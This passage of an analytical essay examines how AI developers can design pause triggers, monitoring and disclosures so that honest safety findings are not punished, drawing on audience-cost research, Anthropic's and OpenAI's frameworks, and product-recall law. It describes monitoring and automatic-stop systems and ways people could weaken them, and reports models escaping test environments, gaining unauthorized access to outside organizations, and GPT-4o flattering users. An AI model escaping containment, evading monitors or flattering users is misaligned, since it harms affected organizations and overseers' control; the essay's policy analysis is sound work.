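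Customers who wanted the model in June would mostly resent the halt, and safety campaigners would mostly resent the restart, so Corvane could lose standing with both groups over the same fortnight.

Researchers still disagree about what drives the penalty. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) questions whether voters are defending their country's reputation, and argues that earlier survey vignettes conflated different sources of disapproval. Its full title lists incompetence, belligerence and inconsistency. If the penalty is mainly for incompetence, the leader has to show that the original decision was reasonable, whereas a leader who seems inconsistent has to show that she still takes her commitments seriously.

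*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) found some support for the second explanation. The study tested whether the public also punishes a president who promises to stay out of a war and then enters it. Its 2,226 respondents read about a president who either threatened to use force or promised to stay out, and who then either followed through or did the opposite. The president lost support for both reversals, and lost more for abandoning a threat ("backing out") than for breaking a promise to stay out ("backing in"). Worry about whether others would believe future American promises explained much of the punishment. Opinions of the president's competence had a more limited and uneven effect.

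This difference is a poor guide to designing an AI commitment because it can be applied in two ways that give opposite predictions. If we compare what each party said with what it then did, a developer that promises to halt at a certain test score and then carries on is backing out. One that says no halt will be needed and then halts is backing in, and should be judged less harshly. But if we compare how much danger each choice involves, the developer that halts late resembles the president who backs out, since the president avoids a war and the developer also ends up with the more cautious policy. On that comparison, the developer that halts late should be judged more harshly.

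### Which reasons reduce the penalty

People judge a leader who explains a reversal much less harshly than one who does not. In an experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), people judged a president who backed down more harshly than a consistent one, unless the president cited new information. Levy and colleagues tested the same explanation and found that it softened judgement of both reversals, especially of backing out. Respondents even rewarded a president who abandoned a threat after citing new information.

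Robison (2016), in *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*, tested other reasons for changing position, on issues other than war. In the first experiment, 1,550 American adults read about an unnamed candidate who had either held one position on an immigration bill throughout or switched. The candidate who switched gave no reason, appealed to fairness, or weighed the bill's likely benefits against its harms, depending on the version. In the second experiment, 1,078 people recruited online read about a member of Congress accused of changing position on a patent bill, who in some versions cited new information or personal conscience.

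Switching without an explanation hurt the politician in these experiments, and a satisfactory justification removed most or all of the damage. Robison defines a justification as accepting responsibility for the switch and giving a reason to see it in a better light. Earlier research on political blame found that this tends to work better than an excuse or a denial. Corvane's second notice, that training had resumed "after further evaluation", is hardly a justification, because it mentions an evaluation but gives readers no reason to prefer the later decision.

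Robison's results suggest that justifications work mainly by persuasion. People who hear a good argument for the new position move towards it themselves, and then have less reason to resent the politician for adopting it. This would explain why a developer needs to do more than sound sincere. If an outsider learns that the model completed 11 of 50 break-ins once the file of solutions was gone, she can see why Corvane should restart.

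False reasons can also persuade. The respondents in these experiments could not check whether the president had learned anything new. If citing "new information" protects a leader, it will also protect a developer that has given in to its largest customer, and every developer will learn to do it. Audiences may then stop believing the claim, which would hurt honest developers most. A developer can make the reason harder to fake by publishing the old and new scores together, describing what changed between the tests, and letting an outside evaluator see the records.

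None of the reasons amounted to an admission of error, either. A president who cites new information implies that the original threat was sensible at the time. Corvane would have to explain that its own staff had left the answers on the machines. That admission might make the testers look less competent but the company more honest. In Dorison and colleagues' first experiment, observers drew stronger conclusions about integrity than about ability, which suggests that the company could gain more than it lost. But the executive in that experiment had made no careless mistake, and a company that the public trusts to contain dangerous software may have more to lose by looking careless.

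### Is the fear larger than the cost?

Decision-makers respond to the penalty they expect, which may differ from the one they would receive. In the earlier calculation, Corvane's head of safety would tolerate $60 million of harm to avoid a fall of 0.3 in other people's belief that she is competent. If the real fall would be only 0.1, she should tolerate at most $20 million, even by her own selfish standards. By overestimating the penalty, she would accept up to $40 million of additional harm. A company could reduce this harm by telling her how people react to reversals.

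Decision-makers may be too afraid of changing course. The penalties in Dorison and colleagues' experiments are moderate. With a *d* of 0.41, a randomly chosen reader of the story about quitting would still rate the executive's integrity higher than a randomly chosen reader of the other story about 39% of the time, even though the executive offered no defence. A head of safety who has a good explanation but expects the reaction that an unexplained reversal would get is probably overestimating the penalty.

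To show that deciders generally fear the penalty too much, though, researchers would have to ask them to predict it and then measure the actual penalty. Dorison and colleagues leave open whether people who cut their losses know they are giving up some trust. If they don't, some deciders may fear the penalty too little.

Dorison and colleagues also tested whether being watched makes people persist. They found no detectable difference between participants who knew that an observer would see their choice and those who knew that nobody would, contrary to what the economic models would suggest. The odds of persisting were 1.05 times as high for observed participants, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.32. The researchers suggest that people may have absorbed other people's standards so thoroughly that they apply them when alone.

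If that is right, keeping a safety team's deliberations confidential will not stop its members worrying about how a reversal looks. They would need colleagues who openly approve of well-reasoned changes of mind, and Dorison et al. recommend that organisations build such a culture. However, the experiment involved tiny sums of money and observers whom participants would never meet. A head of safety whose board decides on her promotion has far more reason to care who is watching.

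### From survey respondents to boards and customers

Respondents in these surveys read a short story and answer questions about it. They have no money in the company, hear no rival's version of events, and soon forget the president's name. Corvane's observers include a customer who has planned a product around the model, investors who can sell their shares, and competitors who would gladly suggest that the company has lost control of its technology. Some of them would examine Corvane's explanation much more closely than a survey respondent, which should make a true explanation more valuable and a vague one less so.

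The audience that matters may be very small. Survey experiments measure the average opinion of hundreds of people, but a safety official's career can depend on three or four directors. If one of them regards any false alarm as proof of incompetence, a favorable survey average will not help her much. However, directors can ask questions and read the test logs, so a well-informed board might be more forgiving than the public.

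Robison also points out that his experiments, like most earlier ones, involve a single switch. People often use "flip-flopper" to mean someone who goes back and forth several times. A developer that deliberately set a low threshold for pausing would do that, perhaps halting and restarting several times a year. Audiences might accept new information as a reason for the first restart but find it less convincing by the fourth, unless the company had told them at the outset to expect repeated pauses and restarts.

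## Writing a trigger that does not punish an honest finding

Holden Karnofsky, who according to GovAI led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published a personal account in February 2026 of why he had wanted it changed. Under the old version, declaring that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down even if no other developer did. Karnofsky thought this would badly damage the company and do the public little visible good. He felt great pressure to find that the models lacked those capabilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough in time. He also said he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls.

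Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year, and the pressure he describes was one of his arguments for it, so he had a reason to emphasize it. But his account is easier to believe because few companies want a senior employee to say publicly that business consequences weighed on their safety findings. His assurance about the calls themselves is harder to assess, because someone whose judgement has shifted slightly under pressure will usually still think it reasonable, and outsiders cannot repeat the assessment.

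Much of the pressure came from how large the consequences of reaching a threshold would be. The thresholds Karnofsky had in mind covered help with the most dangerous weapons and the automation of AI research. People at Anthropic generally took them to require protection against state-backed hackers, and the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause.

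The old policy was already fairly cautious about evidence. According to Anthropic's change log, from October 2024 the company required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. So assessors felt this pressure even though nobody had to prove that a model was dangerous. A developer that wants honest findings has to consider both what the trigger requires an assessor to state and what happens to the company afterward.

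### How likely a danger has to be

The earlier cut-off for halting, *F*/(*F* + *M*), left out the loss from a halt that proves necessary. To include it, let *C* be the loss from any halt and *L* the loss if a danger is real and nobody addresses it. The developer should then halt when the probability of danger exceeds *C*/*L*. The two cut-offs are almost equal when *L* is many times larger than *C*.

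If *L* is 100 times *C*, the line is 1%. Of 100 halts made exactly at that line, 99 will be false alarms on average. The policy still breaks even, because the remaining halt prevents a loss as large as the cost of all 100.

At $4 million a day, a two-week halt costs Corvane $56 million. Suppose a model with dangerous hacking skills would do $5.6 billion of damage if it escaped or somebody stole it, and the trigger reads, "Corvane will halt training if it finds that the model is dangerous." The company should halt once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. But at 5%, the head of safety can trigger a halt only by signing a statement that is 95% likely to be false. A conscientious person would wait at least until the probability passed 50%. At 30%, she could still honestly report that she had not found the model to be dangerous, even though continuing had an expected loss of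 $1.68 billion.

If she signs early anyway, she will usually turn out to have been wrong on the facts, and people will judge her for it. They can't tell from the sentence that she was weighing a small chance of a very large loss. The trigger could state the actual rule: "Corvane will halt training unless its testers can show that the chance of danger is below 1%. We expect most of these halts to prove unnecessary."

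Nobody knows *L* precisely. If Corvane's finance director thinks the damage would be $560 million, he will want a line of 10%, and no test of the model can settle whether he is right. But the company can argue about *L* before it has a particular model to release. Once it has one, anybody who wants to carry on will be tempted to find reasons why the damage would be smaller.

### Proving a danger and ruling it out

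If a trigger requires proof of danger, a company that runs no tests can carry on because it has no proof. A company's assessors therefore have reason to test late, test lightly, or stop as soon as the results become worrying. They can also avoid the trigger without lying, by describing a bad result as preliminary and asking for more evidence, as a careful scientist often would.

Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time in a grey zone, where they can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot persuade others that it is high. A trigger that requires proof of danger never fires in that zone. If the trigger instead fires whenever the developer cannot rule out the danger, it always fires there, which gives the developer a reason to gather more evidence.

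Suppose that Corvane starts with a 10% suspicion that its model is dangerous. A harmless model always passes the test, and a dangerous one passes by luck 20% of the time. After one pass, Bayes' rule gives:

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 2.2%

That is still above the 1% line. A second, independent pass lowers the probability to about 0.4%, and work can continue. A proof trigger would never have required Corvane to run either test. With this trigger, the engineer who wanted a third run after finding the file of solutions would have a much stronger position, because the company could not restart until someone had shown that the existing tests were enough.

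This trigger also makes a false alarm less embarrassing, because "we could not rule it out" remains true after later tests clear the model, unlike "the model is dangerous." Some embarrassment will remain if better testers could have ruled out the danger on the first day.

Assessors can game this design by accepting very little evidence as enough to rule something out. In the example, the two passes are separate evidence only if the tests go wrong for different reasons. If Corvane ran both on the same badly configured machines, the second would add almost nothing. The wording should therefore specify how small the remaining probability has to be and who checks the reasoning. Otherwise, assessors can loosen the standard for "ruled out" to meet a release date.

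### Acting without a finding

Anthropic used a trigger of this sort when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had released every earlier model under the protections of AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Anthropic explains that ASL-3 applied to any model that had reached a capability threshold, and to any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one. The concern was that a model could help people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. For Opus 4, according to the announcement quoted by the Longterm Wiki, clearly ruling out the risk was not possible "in the way it was for every previous model". Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 protections without deciding whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

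The protections were mainly classifiers, which are programs that watch a model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous material, and more than 100 security controls. One control limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so that a thief would have trouble copying the model before somebody noticed. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing the protections because it expected models in the near future to need them, although Sonnet 3.7 did not. The assessors later could not tell whether Opus 4 needed them. Because the company had started early, it could still release the model with the protections in place, though they required a moderate amount of extra computing and wrongly blocked some questions.

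Assessors could admit uncertainty about ASL-3 without much disruption to the company. In Karnofsky's experience, the company and the burden of proof were the same, but admitting uncertainty about the next thresholds might have stopped the company for years. Two cases from one developer are not conclusive, but they suggest that preparing a safeguard early may encourage honest findings more than rewording the trigger does.

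Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nine months later, after work that included a well-resourced randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It had not established that the precaution was a false alarm either. By April 2026 its policy promised to maintain or improve the protections. A precaution the company had described as provisional thus became a standing commitment, although the original question had not been settled. Keeping a classifier in place this way does little harm, but a halt that lasted for the same reason could ruin a company.

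Acting "as if" a model had crossed a line can also help a developer avoid other duties that depend on a formal finding. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how treating a model as if it had reached ASL-3 differed from its having reached it, and wondered whether the distinction meant that Anthropic had technically kept an earlier commitment. A developer can close this gap by making every duty, including the duties to publish and to prepare for the next level, apply whenever it fails to rule out the danger.

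OpenAI reached a similar point with Astra in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates cyber capability as High or Critical. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. No earlier model had been rated above High. After a few days of worrying results, OpenAI concluded one evening that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and announced this the next day. It tightened its security and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

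Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the suspicion. In expert-led tests, the model had taken over a computer through a well-defended browser. It had also found several flaws in an operating system and combined them to gain full control of it. If the trigger had required proof, OpenAI might have run the same work with weaker protection for those 25 days.

That is one success, and OpenAI judged its own case. It also announced the Critical finding together with its conclusion that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, which made the finding relatively easy to admit. A suspicious reader may wonder whether OpenAI would have made it as promptly if the safeguards had been unfinished. But because the restrictions were already in force, the date of the formal finding mattered less than it would have under a proof trigger.

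OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further. It recommends requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Under such a rule, work stops by default and somebody has to argue for continuing, so a pause doesn't depend on anyone declaring a model dangerous. But the person who writes the argument will usually want it to succeed, so the company also needs a reviewer whose job is to find flaws in it.

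### When the clock or the machine decides

OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies the same reversal of burden to a single activity. As OpenAI describes the system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system issues a highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to conclusively clear the activity or pause it.

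A junior engineer paged at three in the morning might not dare to announce that a frontier model is attacking the company. Under this rule, she can report that she is still unsure, and the activity stops when the time limit expires unless someone signs a statement that the alert was false. Only the person who lets the work continue has to sign something they may later regret.

Such a rule is worthwhile even with many false alarms, because an hour's pause costs Corvane only about $167,000. Assuming a pause would prevent a possible loss of $5.6 billion, it is worthwhile even if only one alert in about 33,000 is real. The monitoring costs more. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

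Staff could still defeat the rule by accepting a quick guess as "conclusive", and the research team, which is among those paged, may be keen to save its experiment. Managers could defeat it less visibly by narrowing the definition of a highest-priority alert. OpenAI also only "expects" a pause and does not state what happens if the team carries on. The rule is also slow compared with how fast software can do harm. The company aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so nearly an hour may pass before anyone stops it.

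An automatic trigger is faster. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. When a person orders a stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

An automatic trigger almost completely removes the assessor's problem, because nobody loses face when a machine stops a job. But whoever chooses the settings can still raise the detector's threshold, leave an inconvenient job unmonitored, or switch the detector off for maintenance. A company that uses automatic triggers should therefore record changes to the settings as carefully as it records stops.

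Automatic triggers work best for events that a machine can recognize reliably, such as an outgoing connection, and are much less suited to measuring ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Under a rule to halt at a fixed score on the public test, OpenAI would have halted correctly this time, but it would also have had to halt for a model that had only memorized the answers, much as Corvane did.

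Anthropic has given up two triggers of this sort. Under its first policy, the required protections rose automatically once a model showed some ability to copy itself and survive independently. In October 2024 the company turned that threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation, because it had come to believe that these abilities did not need ASL-3 protection. In the same revision it replaced tests fixed in advance with the affirmative case, because, the company argued, such tests could miss new risks or be too strict. Both arguments are sensible, but the changes moved the decision from a test score back to people who have reputations and a release schedule, which is where Karnofsky later felt the pressure.

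### Responses in steps

A finding that leads to a modest restriction is easier to make than one that stops everything. Suppose Corvane could keep its model off all outside networks for two weeks, which would cost $5.6 million and remove 80% of the danger. The table gives the expected loss, in millions of dollars, for each response.

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Carry on | Restrict | Halt fully |
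|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.6 | 6.7 | 56 |
| 1% | 56 | 17 | 56 |
| 3% | 168 | 39 | 56 |
| 10% | 560 | 118 | 56 |

With the restriction available, Corvane should start acting at a probability of about 0.13%, far below the original 1%, but should not halt fully until about 4.5%, because the full halt costs a further $50.4 million and removes only the remaining fifth of the danger. The head of safety can therefore act on much weaker suspicions and less often has to recommend the full halt that everybody dreads. These thresholds depend on the restriction removing 80% of the danger. If it removed only a tenth, it would mostly give the company a way to look as if it had responded.

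OpenAI's handling of Astra was graded in this way, although its framework is more abrupt. At the Critical level, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguard standards that such a model would need. In August 2026, OpenAI paused only activities that fell short of its new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. This may well be consistent with the framework, since OpenAI had not yet found the model to be Critical and the required halt lasts only until the standards exist. One could object that a company that cannot rule out the Critical level should act as if the model had reached it. The milder response probably made it easier to speak up within a day, but it also gave the company more freedom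 to decide which safeguards were enough.

Graded systems give people more thresholds to dispute. An assessor who would not dare to call a dangerous model safe may be willing to rate it one level too low. The company can also accept the rating but dispute the duties that come with it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model to reach High for cybersecurity. In February 2026, a watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing it, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

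The allegation carried possible fines of millions of dollars, and a lower rating would probably have given the watchdog weaker grounds for making it. If regulators mainly punish companies that rate their models honestly, companies will learn to give lower ratings. Regulators could reduce that incentive by investigating suspiciously low ratings as readily as missing safeguards.

The framework's wording is ambiguous. It requires safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself when the company uses a High-rated cyber model on a large scale internally. But it also says one of the risks arises in combination with a second ability, acting for long periods without human direction. Readers could disagree about whether the safeguards are always necessary or only when a model has both abilities. A company should settle such a question before it has a finished model waiting for release.

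### A report with no automatic consequence

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. In each report, the company presents the evidence about its models, states whether they have crossed the thresholds, estimates the remaining risk and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. A bad finding does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier, because assessors no longer have to argue that a model is below a threshold to avoid a pause.

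He is probably right about that pressure. But a finding with no consequences gives the company little reason to change course. It could publish a frank account of a danger and carry on as before. GovAI doubts that a report that found the risk unacceptably high but still defended deployment would cause the same reaction as a broken promise to pause.

A company can also use a report to argue for carrying on, as Anthropic did with its 186-page report in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That report may have been sound, but once a company uses its reports to defend its schedule, the people who draft the next one know which conclusion would help the company.

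Drafters can game a report without making a false statement by putting the alarming result on page 140, choosing a flattering comparison, or redacting the details that a critic would need. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each report and make the resulting decisions about development, so they are partly judging their own plans, which GovAI describes as Anthropic "grading its own homework".

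Anthropic has some checks against this. Most staff can read the unredacted report and can complain anonymously. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its competitors would create the risk anyway. Outside review is mandatory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. A model is highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and it is plausible that automated research is largely responsible.

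The old pressure could return at that threshold, because declaring a model highly capable could again cost Anthropic a great deal. If the company has such a model and a clear lead over its competitors, its policy commits it to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The word "plausible" helps, because the assessors need not prove that automation caused the acceleration, but they still have to decide whether progress has doubled, and there will be several ways to measure that.

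### When precaution becomes routine

The main objection to triggers that fire on uncertainty is that they will fire constantly, until nobody pays attention. There is some sign of this already. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). Karnofsky feared that people would mostly think a company was crying wolf if it stopped alone, before it could convince others of the danger.

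A simple calculation illustrates the objection. Suppose that one model in 100 is dangerous, and that the trigger catches 95% of the dangerous ones. If it also fires for 10% of harmless models, someone who hears that it has fired should raise her estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 1% to about 9%. If it fires for 90% of harmless models, her estimate should rise only to about 1.1%, so she would be right to ignore it.

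But public indifference does not make the precaution less effective. Anthropic's classifiers block the same requests whether or not anybody finds ASL-3 remarkable. Being routine even has an advantage, since a false alarm does little damage to anybody's reputation when observers expect most alarms to be false. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned users that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The warning would have been more useful if OpenAI had also estimated how often this would happen.

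A developer can also preserve the value of a warning by announcing a precaution separately from a finding. OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August because it could not rule out a Critical capability, and on 1 September it announced that the model had one. The September announcement was informative because OpenAI had not already claimed that the model had the capability to justify the restrictions. Months of treating new models as High had not made the August announcement seem trivial, because it concerned a higher level and interrupted real work.

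This reply is weaker where the precaution depends on human attention. A team that has dismissed 200 alerts may dismiss the 201st out of habit, and the 30-minute rule will not help if somebody marks that alert false after two minutes. Corvane could mix simulated break-ins in with the real alerts and count how many its staff dismiss. If they miss a third of the simulations, the rule is already failing, even if they answer every alert within 30 minutes.

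It is weaker still for expensive halts. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* says the real test is whether OpenAI's framework will hold under commercial pressure. If Corvane had to stop for two weeks over nearly every model, its managers would soon demand a looser trigger, with some justification. Better tests would reduce the number of halts more safely. If a $2 million test could clear nine in ten of the harmless models that the trigger now stops, it would save about $50 million in halts for each harmless model tested. If the trigger instead let Corvane continue until somebody proved the danger, the company would not have this reason to buy the test.

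## Announcing a halt without first settling who was at fault

When a trigger fires, the developer has to announce the halt, usually before it knows what set off the trigger. Corvane halted on a score of 23 and only discovered the file of solutions in the second week. If it had waited to announce the halt until it knew whose mistake the score was, its customers and other developers would have gone a week without a warning, and the people who set up the test would have had a say in when the warning came. But on the first day Corvane also wrongly attributed the score to dangerous skills in the model.

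For decades, makers of cars, toys and medical devices have often recalled products while engineers were still arguing about the defect, and long before a court decided who should pay for it. Publicly traded companies have issued many of these thousands of recalls, so researchers can at least try to use share prices to measure what stopping early costs.

### What a recall does to a share price

The usual method is an event study, which compares a company's share price after an announcement with where it would probably have been otherwise. Researchers estimate how the share normally moves with the market and then calculate, for each day:

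abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share follows the market, and α is the share's average daily return when the market is flat. If β is 1.2 and α is zero, a share that falls 1% on a day when the market rises 1% has an abnormal return of −2.2%. The total over several days is an estimate of what investors expect the recall to cost, including repairs, lawsuits and lost trust.

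Jarrell and Peltzman applied this method in 1985 to 63 American car recalls from 1975 to 1981. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018) recounts their finding that companies lost an average of 2.48% of their share price over the eleven days around the announcement, and that competitors lost money too. The recalling companies' losses exceeded the direct cost of the recalls, which suggests that investors also expected damage to the companies' reputations.

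Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the same recalls in 1988, and most of the effect disappeared. Some recalls came so close together that the losses from one could show up in the figures for another. They kept only the 29 that didn't overlap with another, corrected some classifications, and found an average loss of 0.31%, small enough to be due to chance. Only one of the 29 significantly affected its maker's shares, and competitors were not significantly affected.

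Stephan's own study, an undergraduate thesis, covers 201 recalls of more than 250,000 vehicles each between 1980 and 2016 and also finds no average loss. Over the same eleven days, the companies' shares did 0.3% better than expected, and the reported t-value implies a 95% range of roughly −0.4% to +1.0%. An average loss of 2.48% falls well outside that range. However, 26 of the recalls moved the share price significantly over a five-day window, when chance alone would produce about ten at the usual 5% significance level. Some of those moves may have been gains, but an average near zero won't reassure a manager who thinks her recall could be one that lowers the share price.

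Stephan suggests that car recalls have become so common that investors have already allowed for them in share prices. Corvane would hope to achieve the same by publishing its expected rate of false alarms. AI halts are still rare, so the early ones may cost more than a routine car recall.

Investors may also assume the worst when they lack information. *Market overreaction to product recall revisited* (2004), which examines the recall of Firestone tires on Ford Explorers, concludes that investors first reacted to every potential loss, then corrected as the actual costs became known. Major competitors gained significantly, unlike those in Jarrell and Peltzman's study, probably because they sold substitutes. To limit a similar overreaction, an AI developer might do well to announce quickly how much work it has stopped and what that costs, even if it can't yet explain the cause.

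### Whether investors punish promptness

Managers may hold back a voluntary recall because they fear it would make them look incompetent and hurt their job prospects, according to a review of recall research by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024). The stock market may give them reason to hold back. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) found that share prices fell further after proactive recalls, in which the company acted early, than after passive ones, in which it waited. They suggested that investors took a prompt response as a sign of serious trouble.

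Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who initiates recalls and who cares?*, studied nineteen years of car recalls and found that the American government tended to initiate larger but less hazardous ones, often involving older models and financially weak firms. Manufacturers were more likely to initiate the inexpensive ones. When a manufacturer acts without being pushed, investors can therefore reasonably suspect a more dangerous defect, though perhaps one that is cheaper to fix. Some of the penalty for promptness would then be a reaction to the hazard. To isolate the effect of promptness, researchers would need to compare similar companies that handled the same defect, some voluntarily and some under pressure.

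The evidence is also mixed. In China, investors reacted worse to passive recalls. *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, a Marketing Science Institute summary of research on 280 recalls, reports that initiating a recall voluntarily was among the strategies that served shareholders best over a longer period. Both findings can be true if investors are alarmed in the first week and change their minds over the following years. But a chief executive about to take her company public may care mostly about the first week.

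### Waiting for somebody else to go first

A company can reduce the attention its recall gets by announcing it just after someone else's. *Hiding in the Herd*, a study by Mukherjee and colleagues, examined 3,117 car recalls from 1966 to 2013. Ratchet+Wrench's *Study: Automakers Hold Recalls To Reduce Negative Attention* reports that 73% of them came in clusters, which lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls on average. The company that started a cluster had a share-price penalty 67% larger than the penalties for those that followed. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, a summary from Notre Dame, where one of the researchers works, describes the result as unnecessary delay.

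If the first company to announce a halt loses 67% more than the second, a company avoids 40% of the loss by going second. Suppose announcing first would cost Corvane $50 million in reputation, and announcing second would cost $30 million. Suppose also that its model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 10% chance each month of escaping and doing $5.6 billion of damage. The expected harm from waiting a month is then $28 million. If Corvane would pay for only a tenth of any damage, its expected share is $2.8 million, and it saves $20 million if a rival announces first during that month. The rival may be waiting for Corvane for the same reason.

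Clusters can also form for a better reason, when one company's recall prompts others to check their own products. Something like this happened after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. On the first day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet during tests, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations.

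Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. Anthropic called the review proactive. Casar (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to the company in September, objected that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught any of them. On that view, Anthropic came forward second because it hadn't been looking, which is hardly better than hiding the incidents but calls for a different remedy.

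### How the law separates acting from confessing

American law gives companies several ways to deal with a danger without first conceding blame. One is Fast Track, a programme run by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees household goods. Ordinarily, when a company reports a possible defect, the commission's staff investigate and may make a preliminary determination that the product is hazardous. Under Fast Track, they make no such determination if the company offers to stop selling the product and recall it, and is ready to begin within 20 working days.

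The product leaves people's homes sooner, but the public doesn't get an official finding about how dangerous it was. The commission can still fine a company that reported late, so a company can't hide a defect for a year and then escape the consequences by joining Fast Track. An AI regulator could offer a similar bargain. A developer that halted and reported within a day would avoid a formal finding that it had broken its own framework, but could still be liable for concealing the problem.

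Federal Rule of Evidence 407 offers a related protection in court. If a customer breaks an ankle on a shop's loose stair and the shop repairs the stair the next day, the customer cannot use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent or the stair defective. Without such a rule, a cautious lawyer might tell the shop to leave the stair alone until after the trial. The customer may still use the repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the shop denies that a repair was feasible, showing that it was.

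The rule would help an AI developer less than it helps the shop. It covers only measures taken after an injury, so if Corvane halts, restarts and then hurts somebody, the injured person can use the earlier halt as evidence that Corvane knew of the danger. Federal courts have also often refused to extend the rule to a company's investigation of what went wrong. Corvane's lawyers may therefore be fairly relaxed about a halt but very nervous about a report that explains it.

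A company can also take the action a regulator wants while openly disputing the reasons. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million American cars to change Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. After a long investigation, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had concluded that the software might do too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with that analysis but sent out an update with more alerts, so drivers got the update before the dispute was settled. A few months later, the agency opened another investigation, into whether the update was adequate. Because Tesla and the agency had agreed on a remedy without agreeing on the problem, they had no shared way to tell when it was fixed.

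Most American states have an apology law, which typically stops a patient from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence in a malpractice suit. Many of these laws cover "I'm sorry this happened" but not "I made a mistake." Supporters hoped that doctors would speak more openly and patients would sue less.

Ho and Liu (2011), in *Does Sorry Work?*, found some support for this. After states passed apology laws, more cases were resolved in the short run, and payments for the most serious injuries fell. But McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, found that non-surgeons became more likely to be sued and their cases cost more to resolve, while surgeons saw no substantial change. This may be because an apology can alert a patient to a mistake she would never have noticed, and she can still sue even though the law stops her from using the apology as evidence.

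AI developers face this risk too. When Anthropic contacted the organizations that Claude had broken into, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. By telling them, Anthropic exposed itself to claims it might otherwise never have faced. Making the apology inadmissible would not remove that exposure. A duty to notify might do more, because the company could at least tell its shareholders that it had no choice.

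### A model recall in 2025

OpenAI carried out something close to a product recall in April 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. It first explained that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. In a longer account in early May, it admitted that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behavior was slightly off, and that it had released the model anyway because its other tests looked good.

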